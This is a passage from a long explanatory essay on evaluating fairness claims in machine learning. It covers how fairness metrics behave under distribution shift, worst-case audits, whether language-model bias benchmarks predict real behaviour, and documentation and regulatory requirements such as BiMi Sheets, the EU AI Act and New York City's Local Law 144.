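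Later studies limit the conclusions we can draw from this result but do not overturn it. Cruz and Hardt show only that other methods perform no better than post-processing at the same gap, and Tomar's census tests suggest that closing the gap can greatly reduce performance. Cruz and Hardt also scored every model on the recorded outcomes, whereas Legast and colleagues saw no overall benefit from equalized odds post-processing on less biased test data. Any new method should therefore have to beat post-processing on a same-distribution test set, but post-processing is not necessarily the best way to correct biased records.

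### A protocol

1. **Fix the rules first.** Write down the metric, the smallest improvement that would matter and the rule for choosing settings, such as "the most accurate version with a validation gap below 0.05". Check that the test set is large enough. With true positive rates of 0.8, a margin of 0.05 on one model's gap takes about 490 positive cases in each group.
2. **Repeat the split.** Use at least ten random divisions into training, validation and test data, the same ones for every method, and train with several seeds on each.
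3. **Tune the baselines.** Give ordinary training and post-processing as many attempts as the new method. Choose every version on validation data of a kind that users would have.
4. **Match the gaps.** Compare the new method with the best post-processed model at the same permitted gap, including post-processed versions of the new method's own scores.
5. **Put an interval on every gap.** Give one for each model and a paired one for the change, and show the results of all the splits separately. If the interval for the change includes both zero and an improvement that would matter, report that the test could not decide and collect more cases from the smaller group.

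## Checking whether fairness carries over to new places, times and uses

A method can pass every step of that protocol and still fail in a new setting. A hospital may buy a model trained on another hospital's patients, and a bank may keep using last year's model after the economy has changed. Whether a fairness result still holds depends on how the new setting differs from the one tested.

The new setting may have different people, for example if a clinic's patients are older or include more members of one group. Base rates may differ because a disease is more common there. The features may also relate differently to the outcome, as when a new scanner makes the same tumour look different. Earlier sections used terms such as covariate shift and label shift for differences between groups within one dataset. Here they describe differences between the original data and the new setting, which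 may be larger for some groups than for others.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which common fairness measures stay the same.

| Measure | Carries over if |
|---|---|
| SPD | the features have the same distribution within each group as before |
| Equalized odds difference | the features have the same distribution among people with the same group and outcome |
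| Error rate among people with given features | people with those features have the same chance of a positive outcome |

If only the sizes of the groups change, the SPD and the equalized odds difference stay the same. The original lending model was 80% accurate for Group A and 75% for Group B. If Group B grew from half of the applicants to 90%, overall accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 75.5%, but the gaps between the groups would not change.

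### When base rates change

Suppose a bank's model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and half of each group is creditworthy. Then a large employer closes, and the creditworthy share of Group A falls to 20%. Out of 100 applicants from Group A, the model now approves 16 of the 20 who are creditworthy and 16 of the 80 who are not.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
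| Equalized odds difference | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, both groups | 80% | 80% |
| Approved in Group A | 50% | 32% |
| Approved in Group B | 50% | 50% |
| SPD | 0 | −0.18 |
| Precision in Group A (share of approved applicants who are creditworthy) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision in Group B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A bank that monitored only accuracy and equalized odds would not notice that half of its loans to Group A were now going to people who are not creditworthy.

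Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equalized odds always carries over under this kind of shift, and they derive how far the other measures move:

change in approval rate = change in base rate × (TPR − FPR)

precision = base rate × TPR / approval rate

Here the approval rate changes by −0.3 × 0.6, or −0.18. They also prove that if a model is better than guessing in each group, its SPD can stay at zero only if the approval rates of both groups change by the same amount. In this example, both base rates would also have to change by the same amount.

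The result depends on the assumption that, among people with the same group and outcome, the features have the same distribution as before. Creditworthy members of Group A must look the same in the bank's files after the closure as before it, and so must members who are not creditworthy. This is plausible for a disease that becomes more common without changing its symptoms. Asiaee and Aryan also give credit risk as an example, but the assumption is harder to defend there, because losing a job changes a person's income as well as their ability to repay.

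Equalized odds may not carry over when a base rate changes because the features have changed. In the earlier blood pressure example, if Group A's blood pressures rose over the years to match Group B's, its base rate would rise from 36% to 56%. Its true positive rate would rise from 83% to 96%, and its false positive rate from 16% to 59%.

When the assumption does hold, the bank can estimate the new base rate before it learns who repays:

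base rate = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.2

The bank can then set new thresholds for the new applicants. But it can't tell from the formula whether the assumption holds. If the base rate were still 0.5 and a faulty data feed had lowered the true positive rate to 0.54 and the false positive rate to 0.10, the model would also approve 32% of Group A, and the bank would wrongly conclude that fewer of them were creditworthy.

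Asiaee and Aryan created each shift in a way that preserved the assumption, so their experiments don't test it. On synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the gap in approval rates grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. On a version of Adult resampled to give the groups base rates of 15% and 40%, new thresholds cut the gap in approval rates from 0.189 to 0.013 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In one synthetic test, closing the gap in approval rates raised the equalized odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15.

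### From one hospital to another

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions, using 12,024 cases from a remote diagnosis service in two US states. They tested ten versions of it on 1,924 other US cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points in the US cases and by 12.86 percentage points in the Colombian ones.

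To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the two sets of patients one variable at a time, using weights to hold constant whatever influenced that variable. They found all three kinds of change:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
- Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in how common they were.
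- The images also differed among people with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with one condition had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the US.

None of the conditions in the first table held, so there was no reason to expect any of the three measures to carry over.

Their other test was in a single hospital in Boston. They used records of 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to build a model that predicts who will stay longer than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients in two cardiac units. The accuracy gap between women and men grew from 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but it reversed direction. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

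Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalize the odds between age groups.

| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap after the adjustment | almost 0 | 0.16 (0.05 before) |
| Accuracy gap after the adjustment | 0.8 points (7 before) | 11.4 points (about 7 before) |

A hospital that had tested the adjustment only in its general units would have had good reason to adopt it, but doing so would have made the model less fair in the cardiac units.

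The method for diagnosing shifts can easily miss a change when there are few patients. It also depends on a diagram of which variables influence which, and Schrouff and colleagues describe theirs as purely illustrative.

Two case studies can't show how often fairness fails to carry over. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence from 3,456 models trained on the MIMIC chest X-rays from Boston. There was one model for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. Yang and colleagues tested the models on MIMIC and on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in how often a model missed an illness.

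Models that diagnosed well on MIMIC also tended to diagnose well elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less consistently. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap on MIMIC and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. In half of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the gap on MIMIC was a poor guide to the gap elsewhere, with a negative correlation in five and a positive correlation below 0.5 in three.

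A simple calculation helps to locate the cause:

gap in the new place = original gap + (change for one group − change for the other)

One model trained on the CheXpert X-rays from California missed illness about equally often in women and men there. On another dataset, MIMIC, its rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Developers trying to mitigate bias further on the Californian data would have found almost no gap to correct. To reduce the gap on MIMIC, they would have to find out why the move affected women more.

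Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a model when no data from the new place are available. They applied the rules to models that performed well on the original data, in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. Choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about group membership led to smaller fairness gaps in new places than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. An adversarial form of fair representation learning was the best training method on average. This does not contradict the futility proof, because the test data came from other places.

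The finding is useful, but its p-values make it look more certain than it is. One p-value, about 10⁻¹¹⁷, is far too small to come from 42 comparisons. The calculation seems to treat 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate evidence. The 42 combinations also share datasets and training images, so the rule needs testing on models trained elsewhere.

### Other states, years and questions

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Folktables census data, which several later studies have used. Folktables has five prediction tasks: income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 US states and Puerto Rico.

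When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall unpredictably. The effects of mitigation methods also varied greatly by state. Over time, fairness was more stable than accuracy, with or without mitigation. That is somewhat reassuring for an organisation that keeps using an old model, but the data cover 2014 to 2018, when the US economy grew steadily. They can't show whether fairness would survive a recession that hit one group harder, as in the lending example.

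Results can also change when a model predicts a slightly different outcome for the same people. Adult's income cut-off of $50,000 was nearly twice the 1994 median of $26,000. About 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than the cut-off, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting that everyone earned less than that. An ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women.

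Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from census records that include exact incomes, then varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. The size of the gaps, the conflict between fairness metrics and the effect of mitigation all varied substantially. Equalizing the rate of positive predictions lowered accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A lender interested in incomes above $25,000 shouldn't rely on a result from the usual version of Adult, even for the same population.

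Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 face images for *Face4FairShifts* in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image. In one set of tests, models predicted whether a face was elderly, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute. The researchers split the data randomly in one test, and in another they trained models on three styles and tested them on the fourth, repeating this for each style.

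| | Random split (five methods) | Unseen style (six other methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, gender tests | 74.5–79.3% | 74.6–82.3% |
| Accuracy, race tests | 73.5–76.4% | 69.1–74.5% |
| SPD by gender (absolute) | 0.071–0.092 | 0.125 to about 0.15 |
| SPD by race (absolute) | 0.143–0.155 | 0.160 or more |

The gaps were larger on unseen styles. Accuracy was somewhat lower in the race tests but not in the gender tests. The two columns cover different methods, so they don't show how much any one method worsened. The shift is also more extreme than most organisations will face, since few would train a model on photographs and use it on sketches.

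Another of their tests shows why accuracy on a new style can be misleading. Six methods for coping with new styles were all between 88% and 90% accurate at recognising elderly faces, but their F1 scores ranged from 4% to 46%. A model with an F1 score of 4% must be missing nearly all the elderly faces or wrongly labelling many other faces as elderly for each one it finds. The first failure would also produce a very small SPD.

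### How bad could it get?

No one can test a model in every place where people might use it. A worst-case audit instead calculates the largest gap that any sufficiently similar distribution could produce. *From Fragile to Certified* defines this as

worst-case gap = largest gap in any distribution within distance δ of the data

It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one dataset into another. In its simplest form, raising the income of one applicant in ten by $1,000 counts as the same distance as raising everyone's income by $100.

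The calculation is easiest if δ limits how far each person can move, because then only people within δ of the model's decision boundary can get a different decision. The original lending model approved 40 of 50 creditworthy applicants in Group A and 30 of 50 in Group B. Suppose three of the applicants it refused in Group A and four of those it approved in Group B are within δ of the boundary. A shift could then raise Group A's approvals to 43 and lower Group B's to 26, which would increase the equal opportunity difference from 0.20 to 43/50 − 26/50, or 0.34.

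If δ limits an average over everyone, the auditor has a fixed total amount of movement to distribute. The algorithm in *From Fragile to Certified* uses it on the decisions that widen the gap most per unit of movement, until none is left. These decisions tend to involve people near the boundary and in small groups, where each person has more effect on the group's rate.

**Choosing the distance.** The part of δ that allows for sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people in the data. The rest has to cover real changes, and choosing its size requires judgement. In a test on repeated samples of credit records, with δ set to 0.01, the worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset. This is evidence that the method allows for sampling error, but the test didn't involve a new place or time.

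To allow for real change, a bank could measure the distance between the data from its existing branches or past years, comparing people in the same group with the same outcome, and set δ to the largest distance it finds. It would have to use the same units throughout, because the same δ would permit a much larger change in income if income were measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

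**Reading a wide bound.** A wide bound doesn't show that a model is unfair. It means that the audit can't rule out a large gap after a shift of the chosen size, often because many people are close to the decision boundary or one group is small. The simplest bound in *From Fragile to Certified* is

measured gap + (share of people near the boundary / share of people in the smaller group)

For the equal opportunity difference, the groups contain only creditworthy people. If 2% of all applicants are near the boundary and creditworthy members of Group B make up 5% of applicants, the bound is 0.4 above the measured gap, which is too loose to be useful. The full calculation can give a smaller figure because it uses how many people in each group are near the boundary.

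A narrow bound can give false reassurance. The method assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and keeps everyone's group and outcome fixed, so however large δ is, the bound doesn't cover changes in base rates, such as the one that moved the SPD from 0 to −0.18. A bank can calculate the effect of such shifts separately with the base-rate formula. If each group's base rate could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, that model's SPD could be anywhere between −0.12 and 0.12, provided that the true and false positive rates stayed the same.

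### Do language model benchmarks predict behaviour in real tasks?

Language models are often tested on one task and used for another. Even when a language model is used as a classifier, its measured fairness depends on whether the test set is balanced. Developers often test with benchmarks made of short, artificial questions, which may look nothing like uses such as writing stories or giving advice. For example, Google tested PaLM 2, and Anthropic tested early Claude models, on a benchmark that tries to elicit stereotypes through questions about people.

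*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) studies whether such tests predict gender stereotypes about occupations in more realistic writing. It adapts three measures from existing benchmarks.

| Measure | Short test | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | decide whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about two workers | the model does better when the answer fits the stereotype |
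| Neutrality | continue a phrase such as "accountant is" | occupations are far from an equal split between men and women |
| Skew | the same phrases | the model favours men across all occupations |

The measures can disagree. A model that made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman would have a neutrality score of 1, the worst possible, but its skew would be zero if it made as many occupations all male as all female.

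For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and short texts for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 jobs. Lum and colleagues classified each text by whether most of its pronouns were male or female, then applied the same three measures.

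They tested seven models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Flan-PaLM. The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of its family on all three short tests. On the three realistic tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons, for neutrality in the language exercises and for skew in the bedtime stories. Choosing one of the three Llama 2 models at random would identify the least biased one three times out of nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

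The short tests may still have some predictive value. Nine overlapping comparisons of three models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Chance also inflates the neutrality scores for the realistic tasks, as it does gaps across many small groups. With 30 texts per occupation, a model with no gender preference would score about 0.14. The models are also now several generations old. But a developer who wants to use a short test as evidence about real writing needs to show that the two are related, and Lum and colleagues looked for that relationship and didn't find it. They report that earlier studies mostly found, similarly, that bias measured inside a model, for instance in how it represents words, was of little use for predicting bias in applications.

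Results also differed between the realistic tasks. A model that writes gender-balanced bedtime stories may still produce mostly male user personas for a product team, so a company has to test the task it plans to use the model for. Lum and colleagues wrote their own prompts and acknowledge that real ones would be better. A company that has a record of its users' requests could draw test prompts from it.

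## What to require before accepting a fairness claim

Most people who rely on a fairness claim can't run all these tests themselves. A hospital buying a model or a regulator inspecting a lender has to judge someone else's evidence, and what that evidence includes tends to depend on what someone asked for. Researchers have proposed documents that should accompany a claim, and lawmakers have begun to require some of them, but each document covers only part of what can go wrong.

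### Protocols like those of clinical trials

Jones and colleagues want fine-grained analysis of dataset bias to play a key role in the field, because the value of a mitigation method depends on which bias the data contain. They also suggest that machine learning may need standard research protocols and reporting guidelines like those for clinical trials.

They don't say what such a protocol would contain, but it could resemble the registration of a clinical trial. Before a trial starts, researchers usually register its main outcome and the number of patients they plan to recruit. A fairness researcher who had registered one metric, one rule for choosing settings and ten random splits could not quietly change them after seeing the results. This matters because Chen and colleagues found that the choice of metric greatly changes how often mitigation seems to work.

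The analogy is limited because a trial recruits new patients, whereas a researcher may have explored the Adult dataset for years before registering an experiment on it. Registration also doesn't correct a biased test set, since a researcher can register a test that uses one and run it as planned.

### BiMi Sheets

Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose a standard information sheet for bias mitigation methods. It has six sections.

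| Section | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | name, authors, software version, licence and original paper |
| Method description | the type of intervention, the task (such as classification) and the kind of data |
| Pipeline architecture | the stage at which the method acts and the models it works with |
| Fairness type | the sensitive attributes it can handle, the strength of its guarantee and the fairness definition it enforces |
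| Implementation constraints | programming language, compatible software and data format |
| Tested use cases | the datasets on which someone has tested it, and the results |

Each sheet describes a particular piece of software, which may do less than the method in the original paper. The Disparate Impact Remover, for example, can handle several sensitive attributes according to the paper that introduced it, but the version in IBM's AI Fairness 360 accepts only one, with two values.

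The guarantee has three possible levels. At the highest, the method either meets a fairness limit or fails outright. At the middle level, the user can adjust how strongly the method favors fairness, but the result isn't guaranteed. At the lowest, the user gets neither a guarantee nor a way to adjust the method. Grid search reduction is at the highest level, but according to its sheet, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit the user sets, so a bank that enters 0.05 could get a gap of 0.10. Calibrated equalized odds is at the lowest level, and according to its sheet, it did not seem to improve fairness on the Adult dataset.

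This information is often hard to find elsewhere. Defrance and colleagues searched the online documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits. For 13 of them, they found no clear statement of which kinds of sensitive attribute the method could handle, and for five they found nothing about guarantees.

A sheet would help a hospital notice that a method enforces equal rates of positive predictions when the hospital wants accurate diagnoses. But the format has no field for the kind of bias a method assumes, or for whether its guarantee covers new people as well as the training data. It also lists the datasets a developer used but not whether the test labels were sound. Defrance and colleagues call Adult, COMPAS and German Credit inappropriate as benchmarks, yet several of their own sheets list Adult because developers tested the methods on it. They accept that documentation can't replace an analysis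 of the particular case.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law starts from the data instead of the method. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers of these systems must manage their training, validation and test data in ways that suit the intended purpose. Among other things, they have to:

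- state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent";
- examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find;
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors;
- take account of the place and setting where people will use the system.

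The duty to state assumptions could have exposed the problem in the health-cost algorithm, because its developers would have had to write down that they were using cost to represent need. The same article covers labelling, so a provider with a dataset like the neck MRI scans would have to address its unchecked machine labels.

However, Article 10 concerns data, not results, so a provider could satisfy it with excellent data and still use a mitigation method that makes the model worse for everyone. The article also doesn't specify how to look for bias or how much effort is enough. Ceccon and colleagues hoped their Data Bias Profile would help fill that gap.

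No provider has to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

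One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A timeline from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A company that wants to prepare now for its legal duty therefore has no finished standard for examining its data.

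### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City regulates results. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, as explained in DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

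If the lending model from the first section were a hiring tool, it would select 50% of Group A and 35% of Group B, giving Group B an impact ratio of 0.70. For tools that produce scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio doesn't oblige an employer to stop using the tool.

Like the SPD, the ratio doesn't use recorded outcomes, so wrong labels can't distort it. But it doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people or how many it chose. If an employer halved both selection rates, to 25% and 17.5%, the ratio would still be 0.70.

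Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for enforcing it. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, for 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

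The table compares what each document would reveal if everyone filled it in honestly.

| Failure | BiMi Sheet | Article 10 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's aim differs from the user's | yes | no | no |
| The test labels repeat a bias | no | yes, if the provider finds it | no, but the ratio does not use labels |
| People are missing from the data | no | yes, if the provider finds it | no |
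| Mitigation makes the model worse for some or all groups | no | no | no |
| A combination of race and sex does badly | no | no | yes, for selection rates in all but the smallest groups |
| The improvement comes from luck or tuning | no | no | no |
| The result does not carry over | no | partly, because data must suit the intended setting | partly, because audits are annual |

None of the three would catch levelling down or a lucky result. A registered protocol could catch both if it required reporting results for each group and set the tuning rules in advance.

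### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer claims that their method halves the gap on the Adult dataset but loses 1% accuracy. A reader can test this claim by asking about the aim, the bias, the test set, the results for each group, noise and distribution shift.

The claim doesn't meet the requirement for a clear aim, because it doesn't say which gap it means. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so a model that made no mistakes would have a statistical parity difference (SPD) of 0.20. Reducing the SPD from 0.18 to 0.09 would be progress for someone who wants equal selection rates, but it would move the model's gap further from the one in the data. To meet the requirement, the developer has to name the metric, its formula and the groups, explain why a smaller gap is desirable, and show that they made these choices before seeing the results. Let's assume the developer can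 do this, and that the equal opportunity difference between men and women fell from 0.08 to 0.04.

Next, the developer should explain what is wrong with the data. Incomes that the census recorded wrongly would be label bias, but correctly recorded incomes from a labour market that underpaid women would not. A passing answer would describe how the census collected the records, name a type of bias and estimate its size. A developer who says the method corrects that bias should also show it doing so in an injection experiment. A developer who claims only better performance on similar data doesn't need to show that the labels are biased, but does need a reason to trust them.

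The test set has to suit the claim. A random split is enough to support a claim about performance on similar data, but not a claim about correcting biased records, and the Adult dataset has no more accurate labels to test against. The developer could still meet the requirement with a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result would change if some labels were wrong. An 80:20 split leaves about 10,000 people for testing, including roughly 2,125 men and 364 women recorded as having high incomes. Suppose both the ordinary model and the new one recognise 60% of these men, while the ordinary model recognises 189 of the women and the new one 204. The measured gap between men and women would then halve, from 0.08 to 0.04. If the census had wrongly listed another 36 high-earning women as low earners, and both models also missed them, the true gap would have fallen from 0.13 to 0.09. The new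 method would still have helped, but it would have closed less than a third of the gap.

Results for each group are essential, because two very different methods could support the same announcement.

| | Ordinary model | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning men recognised | 1,275 of 2,125 | 1,275 | 1,190 |
| High-earning women recognised | 189 of 364 | 204 | 189 |
| Low earners wrongly predicted to have high incomes | 475 | 590 | 490 |
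| Equal opportunity difference | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Method 1 recognises 15 more women but produces 115 more false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people the model wrongly selects. Method 2 misses 85 more men and recognises no more women. Before the fairness claim is accepted, the developer has to publish these counts, with the false positives also split by sex, and justify any group's losses.

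The developer must then show that the improvement isn't noise. Suppose Method 1 gained 20 high-earning women and lost five, and gained 20 men and lost 20. The paired formula gives a drop in the gap of 0.04 with a margin of error of 0.03, which is good evidence that the gap shrank but weak evidence that it halved. Although Method 2 is worse, its margin would be only 0.01 if no decisions about high-earning women had changed, because its effect is on the much larger group of men. To pass, the developer must also show similar results on other random splits and compare the method with a well-tuned ordinary model whose thresholds have been set to leave the same gap of 0.04. If that model were 84.5% accurate, the new method would be unnecessary even though it works.

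Finally, the Adult dataset describes Americans in 1994. A lender should ask for the same counts on its own recent applicants, broken down by region if it operates in several. A researcher without access to that data could use newer census records from several states and years. If the developer has neither, the claim can be accepted only as a result about Adult, and a lender would have little reason to act on it.

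### Is this too much to ask?

Cost is the most common complaint about such requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly postponed the problem instead of fixing it. The European Union acknowledges in the new regulation that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards were late.

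This is a serious objection to the Act as a whole, but a weaker one to the test above. Counts for each group, paired intervals and a post-processed baseline need only a few more calculations on data the developer already has. Better labels and data from new places are expensive, so it makes sense to require more of them when the stakes are higher. A few hundred expert labels are justified for a model that screens for cancer, but may not be for one that chooses which advert to show. The Act takes a similar approach to paperwork by letting smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation.

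A harder problem is that many organisations don't know their customers' race, religion or health. The same regulation added Article 4a, which already applies. It allows companies to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also keep the sensitive data secure, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

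These safeguards protect people, but they complicate testing. An outside auditor may have to rely on counts that the company calculates, and a company that deletes the data will have to collect it again to check whether the result still holds a year later. The duty to delete will also make it hard to use methods that need to know each person's group when a decision is made. A company can instead ask a sample of people to volunteer the information, which may be enough to measure a gap. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the company should compare the two on whatever it knows about both.

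The strongest objection is that demanding perfect evidence could block useful fixes. Jones and colleagues point out that researchers rarely know all the biases in real data. If regulators required an unbiased test set, almost no mitigation method would pass, and organisations would keep their existing models, which have not met that requirement either.

The existing model should therefore face the same questions as its replacement. If a hospital can find more cancers in a badly served group by lowering that group's threshold, with a tolerable number of false alarms, it shouldn't wait for a complete theory of its data. It can lower the threshold, record the results for each group and reverse the change if the results are bad. But it can't tell other hospitals, on that evidence, that the method will work for them. Claims need stronger evidence when they are broader or would do more harm if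 wrong. A developer who lacks the evidence for a broad claim can usually still make a narrower one.
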